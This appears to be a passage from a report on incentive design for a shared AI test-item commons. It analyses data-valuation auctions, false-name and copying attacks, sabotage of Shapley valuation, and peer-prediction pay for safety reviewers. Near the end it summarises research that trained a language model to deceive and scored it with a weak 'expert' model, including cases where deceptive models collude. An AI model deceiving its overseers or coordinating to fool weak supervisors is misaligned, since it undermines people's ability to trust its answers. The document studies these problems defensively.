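Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues (2025), in *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing*, try to combine honest cost reports with a reward for quality. "DSIC" stands for dominant-strategy incentive compatible, the stronger of the two standards of honesty defined earlier. Their auction works as follows:

1. The buyer gives each dataset a quality score q and an estimate φ of how much it would improve the model.
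2. Each seller reports a cost r.
3. The buyer ranks sellers by r/(qφ), lowest first, and accepts them in that order until the reported costs use up the budget.
4. Each accepted seller gets the highest cost it could have reported and still been accepted. (The printed formula takes the lowest such cost, which would usually be zero, but the argument for honesty needs the highest.)

As in the reverse auction, each seller then does best to report its true cost. Two of the paper's other claims, that the auction stays within budget and that it resists collusion, fail in a simple case. Suppose two contributors offer equally good batches, each at a true cost of $20,000, and the budget is $50,000. Either could have reported up to $30,000 and still been selected, so the curator owes each of them $30,000 and overspends by $10,000. If they collude and both report $10,000, either could have reported up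 to $40,000, so the curator owes each of them $40,000.

The proof of honesty also requires that sellers cannot influence q or φ. The proposed quality score combines cleanliness, diversity, novelty and complete metadata. These criteria may be adequate for bulk text, but they do not cover whether a test item's answer is right, and a contributor could fabricate tidy, varied and well-documented questions that score highly.

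Someone also has to calculate the scores. *Private Data Valuation and Fair Payment in Data Marketplaces* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes why this is difficult for training data. A buyer who sees the data in order to value them no longer needs to pay, while sellers who do the valuation can tailor their data to it. The paper proposes a joint encrypted calculation, in which the buyer supplies a formula that predicts a dataset's usefulness and learns the values without seeing the data. This assumes that the buyer already has test data to build the formula from, so a commons would again need the trusted reference it lacks.

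## Copied items, split identities and inflated contributions

The valuation formulas treat the list of contributors and their submissions as given, but a contributor can register under several names or submit the same item more than once. Either can raise its pay without improving the test. Posing as several contributors is called a false-name attack. Such attacks are an old problem in auctions and distributed computer systems, but the research on how they distort data valuation deals with training data. This section's figures for test items are therefore calculated by applying the results of that research to the pool of five contributors with 200 items each.

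### Copying and splitting

*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) describes a market with two sellers whose data are identical. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one seller submits a copy under a second name, the market has three identical datasets worth 1/3 each, and the copier collects 2/3. The copy adds nothing useful, so the extra money comes from the other seller. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson, 2023) shows that with K copies, the copier's share is (1 + K)/(2 + K), which approaches 1 as K grows.

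The problem also arises when sellers aren't identical. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that under diminishing returns, one copy never lowers the copier's total Shapley value. The Shapley value averages what a contributor adds over all orders of arrival, so a contributor with two names has two chances to arrive early, when data are worth most. In the paper's example, a player adds 3 to an empty pool, 2 on average to a pool with one other player, and 1 to a pool with two. The Shapley value weights these equally and gives 2. After the player makes one copy, the weights become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the player's total rises to 7/3.

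The Banzhaf weights in the same example stay at 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so one copy earns the copier nothing extra. With k copies, the copier's Banzhaf total changes by a factor of (k + 1)/2ᵏ, so each copy after the first reduces the copier's payment. But a copy also reduces what everyone else appears to add, so copying becomes profitable again if the curator rescales Banzhaf values to fit a fixed budget.

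The next table shows the share of a fixed budget that one of the five contributors would receive under the earlier uncertainty formula, assuming the curator knows that a copy adds nothing to the pool.

| What the contributor does | Shapley | Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits 200 items under one name | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Splits them between two names | 24% | 22% | 18% |
| Submits all 200 under each of two names | 30% | 25% | 0% |
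| Submits all 200 under each of five names | 44% | 12% | 0% |

A contributor gains under Shapley by splitting into several identities, even though every item is honest and appears once. If all five contributors split to the same degree, nobody gains and the curator has more accounts to manage.

Leave-one-out does best here because two copies make each other redundant, so neither earns anything. But anyone who gets hold of another contributor's items can eliminate that contributor's pay by submitting copies. Secrecy makes this harder, but a reviewer could still do it.

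All these rules fail if the curator doesn't recognise the copies. The contributor with five names then looks like five of nine equal contributors and receives 56% of the budget under every rule in the table.

### Why exact Shapley payments invite false names

Providers also gain from splitting their data between names when contributions are worth more together than apart. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example with two providers, A and B, whose data are worthless alone and worth 1 together. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Suppose A divides its data between two names, so that the pool has value only if all three parts are present. Each part then has a Shapley value of 1/3, and A receives 2/3.

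This example also proves their main theorem, that no payment rule can both give every registered name its exact Shapley value and guarantee that no provider gains by using more names. A rule that pays exact Shapley values gives A 1/2 before the split and 2/3 after it, so A gains by splitting. The theorem holds even if every pool is worth either 0 or 1 and adding data never lowers a pool's value.

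The theorem no longer applies if the curator gives up exact Shapley values or finds out who owns each name. Unscaled Banzhaf payments pay A a total of 1/2 if it uses two names and 3/8 if it uses three. Leave-one-out does badly because each part is indispensable and earns the full value of 1, so A doubles its total by using two names. Leave-one-out's good results in the table depend on diminishing returns and would not hold if the curator treated a pool missing any hazard as worthless.

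Making names expensive also helps. If n providers are all indispensable and one of them splits into k names, its Shapley payment grows by a factor of

nk/(n + k − 1).

In a two-provider pool worth $1 million, provider A would gain about $167,000 by registering under a second name and another $83,000 by adding a third. A token registration fee would not deter this, but identity checks or large deposits might.

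### Sabotaging the valuation

*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs neither copied data nor extra identities. It can occur when several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. To calculate Shapley values, a coordinator asks them to retrain the model on many subsets of the data, but it can't see whether each organisation uses the data it was asked to use.

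The Shapley, Banzhaf, Beta Shapley and leave-one-out values are all weighted sums of the results on these subsets. For the Shapley value, an organisation's weight is positive on subsets where it supplies more than its usual share of the data, and negative where it supplies less. A dishonest organisation therefore uses its best data when the weight is positive and corrupts its data when the weight is negative, which makes the data it left out look indispensable.

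In experiments with three organisations, this raised the attacker's Shapley value by 106% to 210%, depending on how the data were divided. Leave-one-out values, which started close to zero, grew up to 500-fold. Values from a version of Beta Shapley that favours small pools rose by 16% in one setting and not at all in the other two.

The remedy, Truth-Shapley, calculates an organisation's total only from runs that include either all of its data or none. The calculation never gives negative weight to a run that includes the organisation's data, so sabotage can only lower its total. A second Shapley calculation divides the total among the organisation's blocks of data. The attack produced no gain under this rule in any of the experiments.

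The guarantee is the weaker, Bayesian kind. It assumes that each organisation believes its full, honest dataset produces the best model. This assumption may fail for an organisation that can fabricate data to suit the coordinator's test. Truth-Shapley also remains vulnerable to copying and splitting because it is still a Shapley value across organisations.

A commons can largely avoid this attack by having the curator hold the items and store each model's results. The curator can then value every subset itself, so contributors have no runs to sabotage. Members could still sabotage runs if they kept their own items and ran them on request. In that case, the curator should collect each member's results once and calculate all the values from that report.

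### Paying less for similar data

Agarwal and colleagues defend against copying by multiplying each dataset's Shapley value by e^(−λs), where s is the dataset's total similarity to the others and an identical dataset counts as 1. With λ = 1, the two sellers with identical datasets each get 1/(2e), or 18%, of the revenue. If one of them adds a copy of its dataset, its total falls to 2/(3e²), or 9%.

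This discount leaves 63% of the revenue unpaid even when both sellers are honest. The mildest discount of this form that always deters copying, λ = ln 2, leaves half unpaid. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a market with anonymous sellers cannot both pay out all its revenue and resist copying, because three identical datasets look the same whether they belong to three sellers or two.

Falconer and colleagues also object that the discount penalises honest sellers whose data happen to be related, and that it lets a spiteful seller hurt a rival. In the example, the copier loses half its own pay, but the other seller's pay drops by three-quarters, from 18% to 4.5%. In a test pool, the discount would penalise two contributors who independently cover the same hazard, even if the curator wanted both.

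Falconer and colleagues propose a different Shapley value for markets in forecasts, which credits each data series only for its direct effect on the fitted forecasting model. The model gives no weight to a noisy copy of a series it already has, so the copy earns nothing and doesn't change what anyone else is paid. This version is less reliable when the series are strongly correlated and observations are few. It also has no obvious equivalent for tests, because a test score is an average over items, with no fitted weights that would be zero for a copy.

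*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) proposes charging every identity a participation fee that offsets what a copy would earn. The fee depends on how much the shared model could improve a participant's own prediction task, so each participant must bring one. Members of a commons use the results, so a fee per member is feasible. But the proof assumes that data become more valuable as others add theirs, whereas test items usually become less valuable as more are added.

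### Valuing items or clusters instead of names

*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) addresses splitting, which it calls a shell company attack, by valuing each data point separately and assigning each group the sum of its points' values. Regrouping the same points under different names therefore cannot change their total value.

Valuing each test item separately favours contributors who supply more items. In the earlier pool, an organisation that supplied 600 of 1,000 interchangeable items received 40% of the Shapley value. Valuing each item separately would give it 60%, exactly what it could have obtained by posing as six contributors with 100 items each, so it would have no motive to split. The rule does nothing about copies, because each copy counts as another item in the contributor's total.

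Burnat and Davidson's defence against copies, the quotient semivalue, works on clusters of similar items:

1. The curator links any two items that are more alike than a set threshold, or that records trace to the same source. Items joined by a chain of links form a cluster.
2. It replaces each cluster with a representative, such as a single copy of a repeated item.
3. It calculates Shapley, Banzhaf or Beta Shapley values for the clusters.
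4. It divides each cluster's value among the names that contributed to it.

An attack gains nothing if it leaves the clusters and their representatives unchanged and doesn't increase the attacker's share of any cluster. Burnat and Davidson tested this in a simulated market for training data with eight providers. They measured manipulation gain, the attacker's total pay divided by what it would have earned honestly. When one provider duplicated its data across two names, the gain was 1.74 under ordinary Shapley payments and 0.96 with clustering, so clustering made the attack slightly unprofitable. Near-copies gave the same figures.

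When the provider divided its data among three names without repeating any items, clustering did not reduce its gain, which was 1.60 under ordinary Shapley payments and 1.61 with clustering. No item under one name resembled an item under another closely enough for clustering to link them. Only a version given the true owner of every item brought the gain down to 1.00. Unscaled Banzhaf payments made both attacks unprofitable without any clustering, with gains of 0.70 for copies and 0.93 for splits, but the experiments did not cover Banzhaf payments rescaled to a fixed budget.

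Clustering can also make splitting more profitable. With a looser threshold, the gain from a disjoint split rose to 1.84, higher than with no defence. This happened because different providers' data fell in the same cluster and the rule divided each cluster's value equally among names, so the attacker got a larger share by using more names. Dividing by the number of distinct items reduced this problem in the simulations. The right threshold also depends on the data. A similarity threshold of 0.95 worked for one set of images but left the gain at 1.78 for news articles, where 0.90 worked.

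### What copies do to the scores

Copies in a test pool also distort the scores. Suppose one contributor submits its 200 items five times each and the other four submit 200 items once. The pool nominally has 1,800 items, and the copier's make up 56% of the average instead of 20%. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent, equally weighted items that would give the same precision, is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

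1,800²/(800 × 1² + 200 × 5²) ≈ 559.

The pool is therefore less precise than the 1,000 honestly contributed items alone, even though it contains all of them. The standard error of the gap between models A and B rises from 1.7 points to 2.3. A curator who assumed the 1,800 items were independent would calculate a standard error of 1.3 points and call the three-point gap statistically significant, when it is only 1.3 times the correct standard error.

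Removing the copies, or giving each a fifth of the normal weight, restores the original precision. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) develops a general theory of such weights, in which similar items share weight and a small change to an item changes the weights only slightly. This avoids a sharp threshold that a contributor could stay just below, but the curator still needs a good measure of similarity.

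### Items reworded by a language model

Exact copies are easy to find, but it is harder to catch a contributor who asks a language model to rewrite each question four times with new names, settings and phrasing. Burnat and Davidson made their near-copies by adding random noise to numerical representations of the data, so their result is weak evidence about paraphrases. A contributor could keep rewriting an item until it fell below the curator's similarity threshold, and then be paid for it as a new item.

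Whether a rewritten item is worthless depends on how models respond to it. Let ρ be the correlation between a model's results on two versions of the same question. If the copier's five versions are all rewordings, the effective size of the pool is

1,800²/(1,800 + 4,000ρ).

This gives 559 items at ρ = 1, about 600 at 0.9 and about 850 at 0.5. When ρ is below 0.36, the rewritten items improve on the honest pool. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance decisions, generated about 45 questions on average from each underlying rule. Results on questions from the same rule correlated at about 0.9, so the whole test held only as much information as about 130 independent questions.

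Even a weak correlation matters in a large family of prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample is 29% of the nominal one. But overlap does not prove cheating. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the questions in the academic test MMLU-Pro by subject. Accounting for these groups raised the number of questions needed to separate one pair of closely ranked models from 432 to 13,621.

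A curator could look for disguised copies in the models' results, since two versions of one question should produce similar patterns of passes and failures. Relying on this check alone would wrongly accuse many contributors. Suppose 20 models each pass 80% of 1,000 unrelated items, with independent results. Any two items have a 0.045% chance of matching on all 20 models, but there are 499,500 pairs, so about 220 would match by luck. Real models tend to fail the same hard items, which would produce more false matches. A curator would do better to use the patterns to choose pairs for a human to review.

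If the curator can identify families of rewritten items, it can pay for the information they add. Five versions of one item with a correlation of 0.9 are worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.9), or about 1.09 independent items. At $100 per independent item, the original would earn $100 and the four rewrites about $9 in total.

Estimating the correlation takes many families, however. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that clustered standard errors are too small when a test draws on few sources, and that many tests have only two to ten. A commons with five contributors therefore can't reliably measure overlap by treating each contributor as one cluster. It needs to group items by the question or document they came from, which a dishonest contributor has an incentive to hide.

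## Paying reviewers and labellers by comparing their reports

A curator needs reviewers to check answer keys, spot reworded copies and grade what models write, and these reviewers can be as careless as the contributors whose work they check. Sometimes the curator can mark their work against a known answer. But whether a model's reply to a question about household chemicals is unsafe may have no official answer and depend on what careful readers think. In such cases, peer prediction pays reviewers according to how their reports relate to other reviewers' reports. Researchers developed it for restaurant ratings, image labels and student grading, so using it for safety reviews extends their work.

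### Why paying for agreement fails

Suppose 90% of a model's answers are safe, and a reviewer who reads an answer carefully judges it correctly 85% of the time. Two reviewers judge the same answers separately, and the curator pays both whenever their verdicts match.

Suppose reviewers are paid when their reports match, 90% of items are safe, and each honest reviewer independently judges items correctly 85% of the time. Two honest reviewers match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. A reviewer who says "safe" without reading anything matches an honest colleague 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78% of the time, and so earns more on average than an honest reviewer would. If both reviewers do this, they match every time.

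Paying reviewers when their reports match gives even those who have done the reading a reason to lie. Unsafe answers are rare, so most "unsafe" verdicts are mistakes. A reviewer who judges an answer unsafe should expect the colleague to agree only 42% of the time, so reporting "safe" is more likely to earn the payment. The curator would then lose the "unsafe" reports that a safety test needs.

### Subtracting the agreement that anyone could get

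Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a remedy for cases where each reviewer judges several answers. In its simplest form:

1. The curator takes an answer that both reviewers judged and adds one point if their verdicts match.
2. The curator then takes a second answer that the first reviewer judged and a third that the colleague judged, and deducts one point if those two verdicts match.

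The verdicts in the second step concern different answers, so they match only as often as the reviewers' general habits would suggest. In the example, the average payments are:

| Behaviour | Match on the same answer | Match on different answers | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 74.5% | 65.7% | 0.088 |
| One always says "safe", the other is honest | 78% | 78% | 0 |
| Both always say "safe" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
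| One reverses every verdict, the other is honest | 25.5% | 34.3% | −0.088 |

If two honest reviewers each have accuracy p and a share q of the answers are safe, each reviewer earns 2(2p − 1)²q(1 − q). The paper's simplified formula omits the factor of 2, but its unsimplified expression, p² + (1 − p)² minus the chance of a match on different answers, gives the right figure. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. Their proof assumes only two possible verdicts, answers that look alike before anyone reads them, and reviewers who don't know whose verdicts the curator will compare with theirs.

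The payments are small, so the curator has to scale them up. If reading an answer takes $5 worth of time, a point must be worth at least $57. If only 1% of answers were unsafe, it would have to be worth about $515. A curator can avoid such high rates by giving reviewers a batch with a larger share of suspicious answers. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe answers, about $20 a point is enough.

An alternative called the peer truth serum divides the reward for a match by how common the verdict is. Honest reviewers say "unsafe" 22% of the time, so a match on "unsafe" earns 4.5 points (1/0.22) and a match on "safe" earns 1.3. Blind verdicts earn 1 point on average and honest ones earn 1.26. According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), this rule relies on the "self-prediction" condition that a colleague is more likely to give a certain verdict if the reviewer reached it than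 if the reviewer reached any other.

### Verdicts with more than two grades

Safety reviewers often use a scale, and rewarding only exact matches then gives them a reason to blur it. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, analyse this with a table they call the Delta matrix. Each entry is

Δᵢⱼ = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j),

the chance that two honest reviewers give verdicts i and j to the same answer, minus the chance of that pair on different answers. Suppose that reviewers call 70% of answers safe, 17% borderline and 13% unsafe, and that the entries are:

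| | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.110 | −0.039 | −0.071 |
| Borderline | −0.039 | 0.031 | 0.008 |
| Unsafe | −0.071 | 0.008 | 0.063 |

If only exact matches count, honest reviewers earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.204. If they agreed to call every unsafe answer "borderline", they would earn 0.220, because the two entries of 0.008 would also count as matches.

Shnayder and colleagues propose a remedy called correlated agreement, which treats any pair of verdicts with a positive entry in the matrix as a match. Honest reviewers then also earn 0.220, so they gain nothing by blurring. The method guarantees that no strategy pays more than honesty and that reporting without reading pays strictly less, but other strategies can still tie with honesty. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) states that honesty is strictly best if no two rows and no two columns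 of the matrix have the same pattern of signs. Here the rows for "borderline" and "unsafe" have the same pattern, so reviewers lose nothing by confusing the two grades, even though a regulator might care a great deal about the difference.

The problem is common in practice. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments by students in 17 online courses. Exact matching would have been safe for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with four or five.

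The curator has to know which verdicts tend to occur together. With many reports, it can estimate this from the reports, but the guarantee is then approximate.

### Forecasts, surprises and shared information

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the original method in 2005. It needs only a single answer to compare. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) credits it as the first to make honesty a strict equilibrium without any checking, meaning that anyone who is dishonest while everyone else is honest does worse.

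It uses a proper scoring rule, a way of paying forecasters that gives them the highest expected reward for stating their true beliefs. The logarithmic rule, for example, pays ln q to a forecaster who gave probability q to what then happened. Someone who believes that the chance of an event is p expects

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is highest at q = p.

The curator converts each verdict into a forecast of what the colleague will say. In the two-verdict example, "unsafe" becomes a 42% forecast that the colleague says "unsafe" too, and "safe" becomes a 16% forecast. A reviewer who judged the answer unsafe expects a score of −0.68 for saying so and −0.87 for lying. (The curator can add a constant to keep payments positive.)

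The method requires the curator to know all these probabilities in advance and the reviewers to share the same beliefs about them. A more serious weakness is that reviewers score higher if they both always say "safe" (−0.18 each) than if they work honestly (−0.50 on average).

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) needs no advance knowledge. It asks each reviewer for a verdict and a forecast of everyone else's verdicts, then rewards accurate forecasts, as well as verdicts that turn out more common than people predicted. If reviewers typically predict that 20% will say "unsafe" and 30% do, that verdict earns ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, while "safe" earns ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. This encourages reviewers to give their real verdict even when they expect to be in the minority. Someone who finds an answer unsafe takes that as evidence that others will too, and so expects "unsafe" to be more common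 than the group predicts.

Prelec proved that no equilibrium pays reviewers more in total than honesty does. But the proof assumes infinitely many reviewers who share the same prior beliefs. Later versions work with small groups, though Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that in the best known of these, reviewers earn the highest possible reward by agreeing blindly. Large groups are also a bad fit for secret items, because each extra reviewer could leak them.

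Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, explain why such different rules work. Each in effect pays a reviewer for the mutual information between their report and a colleague's, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) ln[P(x, y)/(P(x)P(y))].

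Garbling a report can never increase this quantity. In the two-verdict example it is 0.030, and it would fall to 0.017 if the reviewer reversed 10% of verdicts at random. It also equals the amount by which an honest verdict improves the average logarithmic score of a forecast of the colleague's verdict. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment of 0.088 can be explained in the same way using a different measure of information, the total variation distance between the actual joint distribution of the two reviewers' verdicts and the one expected if their verdicts were unrelated.

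With very many questions, Kong and Schoenebeck's own payments make honesty a dominant strategy, which is a stronger standard than equilibrium. But if a colleague's reports have nothing to do with the answers, every strategy earns zero, so a reviewer earns nothing extra by reading the items and reporting honestly. Kong and Schoenebeck also prove that, without prior knowledge, no rule that makes honesty an equilibrium can pay honest reviewers strictly more than reviewers who all swap the labels, calling unsafe items "safe" and safe items "unsafe". Reviewers are unlikely to do this, since it takes coordination and gains them nothing.

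The practical requirements differ considerably:

| Method | What reviewers report | What the curator must know | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original peer prediction | One verdict | How often each pair of verdicts occurs | Reviewers share these beliefs |
| Bayesian truth serum | A verdict and a forecast | Nothing | Shared beliefs and unlimited reviewers |
| Same-minus-different matching | Several verdicts | That reviewers beat guessing | Two possible verdicts, similar answers |
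| Correlated agreement | Several verdicts | Which verdicts go together | Similar answers |
| Mutual-information payments | Many verdicts | Nothing | Similar answers, unlimited in number |

All five assume that reviewers care only about their pay and effort. That assumption fails for an employee of the company whose model is under review.

### Shortcuts and collusion

Subtracting agreement on different answers stops reviewers from profiting by ignoring the answers completely, but not by sharing a shortcut. Suppose 22% of the answers contain a certain word that has nothing to do with safety, and every reviewer just scans for it and says "unsafe" only when they see it. They match on every shared answer and on 65.7% of different ones, so each earns 0.343, almost four times as much as honest reviewers.

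Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem has no general solution. If a rule pays people only for their reports, needs no prior knowledge of how those reports relate, and works for any group of three or more, then in some situations everyone would be better off reporting an irrelevant feature that is easy to observe. This is because pay depends only on the reports, so two features of the answers that produce the same pattern of reports earn the same pay, and people do better by reporting the one that takes less effort.

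Whether reviewers would find a shortcut depends on the material. Gao and colleagues give the example of students who grade essays by their length or grammatical mistakes. Safety reviewers could as easily check whether the model's answer opens with an apology. Because apologies are somewhat related to safety, this shortcut is harder to notice than an unrelated one. It is no less damaging, because the answers that matter most are those that apologise and then help anyway.

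Deliberate collusion pays even better. Reviewers who secretly agree to call the same random half of the answers unsafe earn 0.5 each when the curator compares them with one another, and nothing when it compares them with honest reviewers. Pairing reviewers at random limits the gain. In a group of 20, two colluders would be paired only one time in 19 and average 0.026, well below the honest reviewers' 0.088. Five colluders would average 0.105, more than honest reviewers, and would also save effort. A commons could reduce the risk by comparing reviewers only with people from other organisations.

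### When plain spot checks do better

A spot check compares a random part of a reviewer's work with a trusted verdict. Gao and colleagues show that checking some verdicts and using peer prediction for the rest can be worse than checking some and paying a flat fee for the rest.

Suppose that experts can always tell whether an answer is safe, that reading costs a reviewer $5, and that a point is worth $400. The curator scores checked verdicts by the same subtraction as before, so an honest reviewer earns 0.126 points per check and a reviewer who uses the irrelevant word earns nothing. With a flat fee for unchecked work, honest reading pays for itself once the curator checks

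p = 5/(0.126 × 400) ≈ 10%

of verdicts, whatever other reviewers do. With peer prediction for unchecked work, the shared shortcut pays so well that the curator would have to check about 70% before honesty became the better option for the group.

Gao and colleagues prove the general result for any peer-prediction rule under which the shortcut is an equilibrium that pays everyone more than honesty when effort is free and nobody checks. Under mild conditions, this includes every rule they knew of that works without prior knowledge. The intuition is that with flat pay each reviewer has only the curator to consider, while peer prediction gives each reviewer a reason to do whatever the group does.

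The theorem covers only the number of checks and ignores the expense of the payments, so it suits rewards in course marks better than rewards in money. It also requires trusted verdicts, and Dasgupta and Ghosh reject random checks because they think a wastefully large number would be needed. I think the comparison still favours checks for a commons, except where experts disagree about what counts as unsafe.

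Paying reviewers for plain agreement with an expert again rewards laziness, because an honest reviewer agrees 85% of the time and one who always says "safe" agrees 90% of the time. The subtraction solves this, but a curator can also solve it by slipping in old answers on which experts have already agreed, half of them unsafe. An honest reviewer then gets 85% of these hidden checks right and a lazy one 50%. If one answer in ten is a hidden check, a bonus of about $143 for each correct verdict covers the cost of reading, compared with about $400 a point under the subtraction. The old answers must look like new ones, which may be difficult if they came from an older model.

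### Whether each reviewer gets a fair payment

The guarantees so far concern average pay, but a reviewer receives a single payment, which may differ from the average. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (Kong, Ma and Wu, 2019) gives a version of the subtraction that uses all the available comparisons, paying the average match on the same items minus the average match on different items. For two honest reviewers in the safety example, the payment averages 0.088 however many answers they share. With 20 shared answers, its standard deviation is about 0.091, so honest reviewers would often receive negative payments. With 200, the standard deviation falls to about 0.029.

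Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, define a payment rule's measurement integrity as its ability to reflect the quality of each person's reports. They tested a range of rules on simulated classes of 500 students who graded one another's work, and on more than 10,000 real grades from four terms of a university algorithms course. They first assumed that everyone was honest, and found that payments under most peer-prediction rules tracked accuracy less well than under a simple baseline that pays graders for being close to the average grade.

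But that baseline was easy to exploit. In simulated classes of 100, students who shifted their grades towards the usual mark rose in the payment ranking, and giving everyone full marks worked well once many others did the same. The rules that measured quality best were generally the easiest to manipulate.

A few rules did reasonably well at both. They fitted a statistical model of each grader's bias and reliability, then paid for shared information. Under the best of these rules, the simple tricks that Burrell and Schoenebeck tried gained students essentially nothing on average, but the pair did not test shared shortcuts. The statistical model came from earlier research on how students grade. Nobody has an equivalent for safety reviewers, though a commons could build one from its hidden checks.

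Besides being unfair, payments that mostly reflect luck would be a poor guide to whose verdicts to trust. A curator may want to use past payments for that purpose, much as PeerBench gives its reviewers reputations.

### Experiments with people

Gao and colleagues describe the experimental evidence as mixed. They list three studies in which people reported truthfully, including one that asked researchers about their own questionable research practices. In a fourth, from 2014, participants coordinated on uninformative reports. Shnayder and colleagues suggest that another 2014 study didn't find this problem because it offered many possible answers, which made it harder for participants to settle on the same one. Reviewers choosing between two verdicts in a safety review would not have that difficulty.

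In the experiment closest to a reviewing job, students in an artificial-intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university, graded one another's quizzes for extra credit. Burrell and Schoenebeck report that students rewarded under a form of the peer truth serum graded more accurately than those rewarded under simpler rules. It isn't clear whether they tried harder or gamed the system less, but either would be useful to a curator.

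Spot checks have also been used in practice. Gao and colleagues used a grading system with checks by teaching assistants in a large class for three years, and report that it worked well. None of these studies involved professional reviewers with large sums at stake, so they provide little evidence about how an organisation would behave if it could profit from a shortcut year after year.

### Scoring language models by what their answers predict

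Models can take the reviewers' place. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to score written answers, with a second model to do the forecasting:

1. Several participant models answer the same question.
2. One answer serves as the source and another as the target.
3. An "expert" model, which can be much weaker than the participants, calculates how probable the target's text is, first without seeing the source and then after seeing it.
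4. The source's author earns ln P(target | source) − ln P(target).
5. The process repeats for every pair of participants and every expert.

An informative answer should help the expert predict what other models say, including their mistakes, while a deceptive answer should mislead the expert. The experts are also scored, using the logarithmic rule, which rewards honest probabilities.

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem states that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium pays any of them more on average. Their second theorem drops the shared beliefs. Honesty is then within ε of each model's best strategy, with probability 1 − δ, if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

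(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ).

Here I₀ limits how strongly one answer can predict another, L₀ limits how far the models' beliefs can differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. With I₀ + L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and four possible answers, the theorem requires about 720 participants and 720 experts. The experiments mostly used a few participants and a single expert, so the theorem does not support their results.

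Those results are partly encouraging. Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects and trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive. They then retrained it to prefer answers that scored well under peer prediction, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than training on the direct judgements of a model with 7 billion parameters. In other tests, direct judging did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the expert's size. They argue that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on the source, and a misleading source damages its forecast more.

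The same dependence means that stronger experts can make the scores worse. In one test, Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were correct:

| Parameters in the expert or judge | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Direct judging | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

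With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain why they turn negative. A larger gap didn't always help to catch deception either. When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model competed, the honest copy scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, and the 81% came from an expert larger than the model it was scoring. Qiu and colleagues advise trying several experts on questions with known answers before choosing one, so the method still needs some trusted answers.

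The subject also matters. Averaged by subject, the scores correlated with accuracy at about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Judging whether an answer is harmful probably resembles the humanities more than mathematics, so safety review is one of the less promising uses.

Neither theorem covers collusion, which remains an open problem. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four with one, two or three deceptive members. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deception earned more than honesty once half the group was deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honesty still earned more when half the group was deceptive, and the results were inconsistent when three members were. The deceptive models were following instructions and did not plan together. Models from one developer, or models trained on similar data, could make the same errors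 without any plan, and those errors would look like good predictions to the expert.

### Paying for closeness to the median

Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation*, designed a system called CoEvalChain in which many parties run a benchmark on the same model and report its score. It is a useful test of simple consensus pay, although the payments exist only in simulation and the web platform is not yet public. Evaluators first put down a deposit and lock in their scores, so that they can't copy one another. The system then divides 100 tokens among them in proportion to

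wᵢ = exp(−(sᵢ − M)²/(2σ²)),

where sᵢ is evaluator i's score and M is the median. The tolerance σ is 1 to 1.5 times the median distance from M.

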